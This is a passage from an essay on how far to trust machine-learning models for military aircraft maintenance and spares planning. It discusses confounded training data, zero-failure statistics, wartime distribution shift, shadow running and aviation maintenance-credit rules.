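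Their caution proved justified. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable additive model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It ranked patients correctly 85.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 for logistic regression and 84.6 for random forests, an opaque method. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, and also suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the network of the 1990s had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed because the rule-based system had produced no rules about them.

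An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed the problem with rating asthma as low-risk. The patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so this rating improved the model's score.

Maintenance data could easily mislead a model in the same way. Suppose 100 of a fleet's 1,000 gearboxes have had vibration complaints, so mechanics inspect them every week. One of the 100 fails in a year, compared with 18 of the other 900. A model trained on these records would learn that a past complaint halves the risk, and a test on another year's records would confirm it. If the squadron then stopped the weekly inspections because the model rated those gearboxes as safe, perhaps ten of them would fail.

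London replies that the pneumonia model was correct about patients under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide whom to admit. He recommends testing a model on the exact decision it will inform. He also warns that people who can read a model may be tempted to treat its patterns as causes. He is right about the mistake, but testing the admission decision would have meant sending people with asthma home to see what happened. Reading the model first is much safer. Engineers can do that once for each version, so the case supports Wood's view that explanations help designers most.

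### What a clean record proves

A model that has never failed in testing may still fail sometimes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* makes this point to surgeons, using a rule that the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If each trial has an independent chance *p* of failure, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5 per cent likely:

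(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To lower that bound to 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 clean trials, or about 474,000 trials in total if one fails. Even a system that fails once in a million trials on average has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300,000.

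Testers also have to count only the trials that bear on the error they are measuring. If 20 gearboxes in a fleet start to fail each year, testers get only 20 chances a year to see whether a monitor catches a failing gearbox. Thousands of flights with sound gearboxes show only how often it raises false alarms. Testers would need 15 years to collect 300 failing gearboxes, and even if the monitor caught all of them, they could conclude only that it misses no more than about 1 in 100.

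Engineers can do better by combining the monitor's miss rate with the rate at which damage begins. If damage begins once in 10,000 flying hours and the monitor misses 1 case in 100, damage goes undetected about once in a million flying hours. Engineers can reach that figure without 300,000 damaged gearboxes, but they need a reliable count of how often damage begins.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object that the 3 ÷ *n* rule leaves out everything people knew before the test. They prefer Bayesian methods, which combine earlier knowledge with the new results, and warn that cautious upper bounds can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a monitor has caught all of 100 damaged gearboxes, while the existing inspection is known to miss 2 per cent. The upper bound on the monitor's miss rate is 3 per cent, so a manager comparing the two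 figures would keep the inspection. But if similar monitors have missed 1 case in 200, a reasonable estimate of this one's miss rate is 1 in 300, which is much lower than the inspection's.

Earlier knowledge is useful only if it is stated honestly, and a supplier may be generous about which monitors count as similar. Winkler and colleagues note that even priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting recommendations. After 100 trials without a failure, two common neutral priors give estimated failure rates of about 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

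### How war changes the odds

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose a model passes 300,000 peacetime trials, but a tenth of its wartime cases involve conditions that nobody tested, such as dust, battle damage or three times the usual flying hours. If the model fails on 1 in 100 of those cases, its overall wartime failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, or 100 times the bound from the trials.

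Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that civilian models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. They also cite research which found that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those that rely on physics. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, emphasises that wars produce too little data to fix this.

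Probasco and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny for predictions unless well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data support them. By this standard, a gearbox monitor should adapt to war better than a forecast of spares demand, because bearings wear out for physical reasons, while demand also depends on what commanders and their enemies decide.

In war, even an accurate failure forecast can lead to the wrong recommendation. Wood and colleagues describe a war of attrition in which commanders expect to lose some vehicles or aircraft soon and give them only basic maintenance. A model trained in peacetime might keep recommending new parts for them. Developers could retrain it, but large-scale retraining might disrupt operations.

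An enemy may also look for the model's mistakes. If the software accepts only one kind of false stock request in 100,000, random tests will rarely reveal it, but an enemy who discovers it can send the same request every day. The failure rate in random tests is therefore a poor guide to how often the software will fail when an enemy chooses the requests.

Knowing how a model works helps people judge whether it will stay reliable in new conditions. An engineer who knows that a monitor detects the knock of a damaged gear tooth has some reason to expect it to work in a desert, and can check whether extra vibration from rough airstrips would hide the knock. Test scores alone don't provide this guidance. But readable models can also fail in war. A useful-life threshold of 1,200 hours, calculated from flights off paved runways, may be far too high for an aircraft that lands on sand.

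### Working without a full explanation

Offices can reduce the risk of an opaque model by running it alongside the existing process without acting on its recommendations, which costs little and endangers nobody. Staff later compare the recommendations with what happened. For example, planners might pack kits in the usual way for six months and record what the model would have packed.

Shadow running would not have revealed the asthma problem, however. Doctors would have kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care, and the model's predictions would have looked excellent because those patients kept surviving. The weekly inspections in the gearbox example would hide the mistake in the same way. The only way to find out what happens when people follow the model is to have some of them follow it, preferably on parts whose failure has minor consequences.

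Another safeguard is to limit what people may use the model for. London compares this to the approved uses of a drug. A model that passed its tests on B-1 valves would be approved only for those valves, and using it on another aircraft would require new tests. Probasco and colleagues worry about large-language-model assistants that their makers advertise for everything from identifying enemy units to sending commands to vehicles. Nobody can properly test such a broad range of tasks. CSET wants commanders to decide when, where and in what context units may use decision-support software.

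After deployment, staff need to check that the model still works. CSET recommends that units regularly renew their certification to use such software, and that each unit has an officer who records the software's errors. If 10 per cent of a model's alerts are normally false, staff should expect about five false alerts in the next 50, and the chance of 11 or more is only about 1 per cent. It would therefore be sensible to stop and investigate if the count reached 11. But this check requires the kind of outcome data that the 2022 audits found missing, and in wartime a depot may take months to report whether a removed part was failing.

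A service can also give a model more authority in stages. Browne and Bailey propose that military AI meet a minimum standard on five criteria before full deployment: alignment with commanders' intent, justified confidence from testing, governance, data, and the readiness of its users. They accept that building confidence may take thousands of simulated cases and delay deployment, but think the possible consequences of failure in combat justify this. A maintenance model might start with shadow running, then be allowed to add inspections, then order parts, and finally lengthen the intervals between inspections.

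### When a monitor may replace an inspection

Aviation has decades of experience with this last kind of step. When engineers may rely on monitoring to change or replace a maintenance task, they call this airworthiness credit or maintenance credit. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) notes that strict rules are meant to keep aircraft airworthy throughout their lives. An operator therefore can't drop an inspection just because some software seems to work.

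Earning maintenance credit would mean fewer inspections that require mechanics to take machinery apart. According to Aerossurance's *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit*, operators of offshore helicopters in Britain and Norway wanted this when they introduced health and usage monitoring systems around 1990. Companies were still presenting new plans for credits in December 2015.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the rules for civil helicopters in Europe. EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) distinguishes vibration monitoring that receives credit from monitoring that only provides supplementary information. Manufacturers must make clear that a supplementary system has no approved safety benefit and cannot replace any existing task on which safety depends.

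Applicants for credit must show that the system detects damage early and reliably. EASA may set a less demanding safety target for the monitoring system if mechanics also continue to inspect the part. They must inspect it at least once between the time damage becomes detectable and the time the part would fail, and two or more inspections in that period can justify an even lower target. Applicants can also seek a lower target by showing that damage rarely begins. If failure of the part would be catastrophic, damage may begin no more than once in 100,000 flying hours. Evidence from the same design in service carries more weight than evidence from similar designs.

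*Aeronautical Design Standard 79-A Handbook For Conditioned Based Maintenance Systems* (Cruce and Lewis, 2010) summarises the US Army's own handbook. Under the handbook, before lengthening the time between overhauls, engineers should generally take apart at least five of the components and confirm that the monitor's readings match their condition. They should not more than double the current interval until the component qualifies for "on-condition" maintenance, in which mechanics overhaul it only when evidence shows a need.

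To qualify, the monitor must correctly detect at least three examples of every credible type of failure. Engineers can wait for these failures to occur in service, or deliberately damage parts and run them on a test stand. The targets are to detect 90 per cent of faults and to keep false alarms to no more than 5 per cent of removals. If the monitor misses a fault in a critical component, engineers must find out why before extending the interval further. The Army has since revised the handbook (Maneice, 2015, *New standard aviation handbook up for review*), so the current figures may differ.

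The handbook's calculation uses the strength of the signal, so engineers can confirm a difference with three damaged parts if the readings are at least three standard deviations from the normal average. If they only counted detections, they would need 29 out of 29 to demonstrate 90 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence. Three out of three would be weak evidence, because a monitor that catches only 70 per cent of faults would pass that test about a third of the time.

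The Army can accept a small number of tests because engineers already know why a damaged gear vibrates differently. Cruce and Lewis write that every method in the handbook "must be based in physics". A neural network that flagged gearboxes using a mixture of supply records and repair notes would have no such physical basis, so it would need many more successful detections to be trusted as much.

The Army also does not want monitoring systems to become critical, so a helicopter must still be allowed to fly if its monitor is broken. A unit that has replaced an inspection with monitoring therefore needs to keep the tools and skills to resume that inspection.

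### The price of waiting

Testing takes time, and aircraft can fail while people wait for the results. The January 2026 memorandum treats slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfect AI, and this is partly right. If the Army had kept its Apache monitoring in testing for two more years, the crew with the faulty nose gearbox might have taken off without a warning.

Whether to wait depends on how likely the tool is to work and how soon people would notice if it didn't. Suppose a working tool would prevent two aircraft groundings a month and a faulty one would cause four. A six-month test would reveal which it is. Waiting for the test gives up 12 prevented groundings if the tool works. If it doesn't, and the squadron would take ten months to notice, using it immediately causes 40 extra groundings. With *g* as the chance that the tool works, waiting is better when

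40 × (1 − *g*) > 12 × *g*, or when *g* is below about 77 per cent.

If good monitoring would expose a faulty tool within two months, using the tool would cause only eight extra groundings. Waiting is then better only when *g* is below 40 per cent. A service that wants to move fast should therefore invest in monitoring first. Early use is harder to justify if the service treats tests and outcome records as obstacles.

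The calculation works for groundings because a squadron can recover from them, but switching the software off two months later can't bring back a crashed helicopter and its crew. The Apache warning also supports speed only where software adds warnings without removing inspections, as that monitor did. A commander short of aircraft in wartime may reasonably skip an overhaul on the advice of an untested model, but should know that the model is untested.

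### Different standards for different uses

Requiring the same proof for every recommendation would delay harmless tools or let dangerous ones through. These standards would suit the main uses in maintenance and supply:

| Use | Likely cost of an error | Evidence before use | What people need to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a quick inspection | Wasted labour | Shadow running, count of false alarms | Which component to inspect |
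| Replace a working part early | A spare and some labour | Share of removed parts that were failing | Suspected fault and past accuracy |
| Choose spares for a kit | Grounded aircraft | Replay of past deployments | Flying plan, forecast, prices, existing stock |
| Move stock between bases | Shortage at another base | Trials with moves that are easy to reverse | Alternatives and what each base would lose |
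| Lengthen an overhaul interval | Possible failure in flight | Teardowns, extensions in small steps | Physical link between signal and damage |
| Replace a gearbox inspection | Possible loss of aircraft and crew | Detections of every failure type, parallel inspections at first | The same link, and faults the monitor can't detect |

Opaque models are easiest to defend when they only add inspections, because the mechanic who inspects the part checks the alert independently. But even these models become risky if they produce so many alerts that mechanics neglect their scheduled work.

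Planners who manage spares and stock movements still need reasons for a forecast, even when the software has a long record of accuracy, because they may know something that is missing from its data. Seeing the inputs and alternatives can meet that need without a full explanation of how the forecasting model works.

Overhaul intervals need the most care because one decision affects every aircraft of a type. An engineering office that wrongly doubles an interval leaves hundreds of gearboxes in service too long, whereas a mechanic who wrongly dismisses an alert may cause one to fail. The office usually has months to decide, so it can take gearboxes apart and have engineers examine what the model has learned. If the evidence is too weak to justify a longer interval, squadrons can still use the model to add inspections while they collect more.
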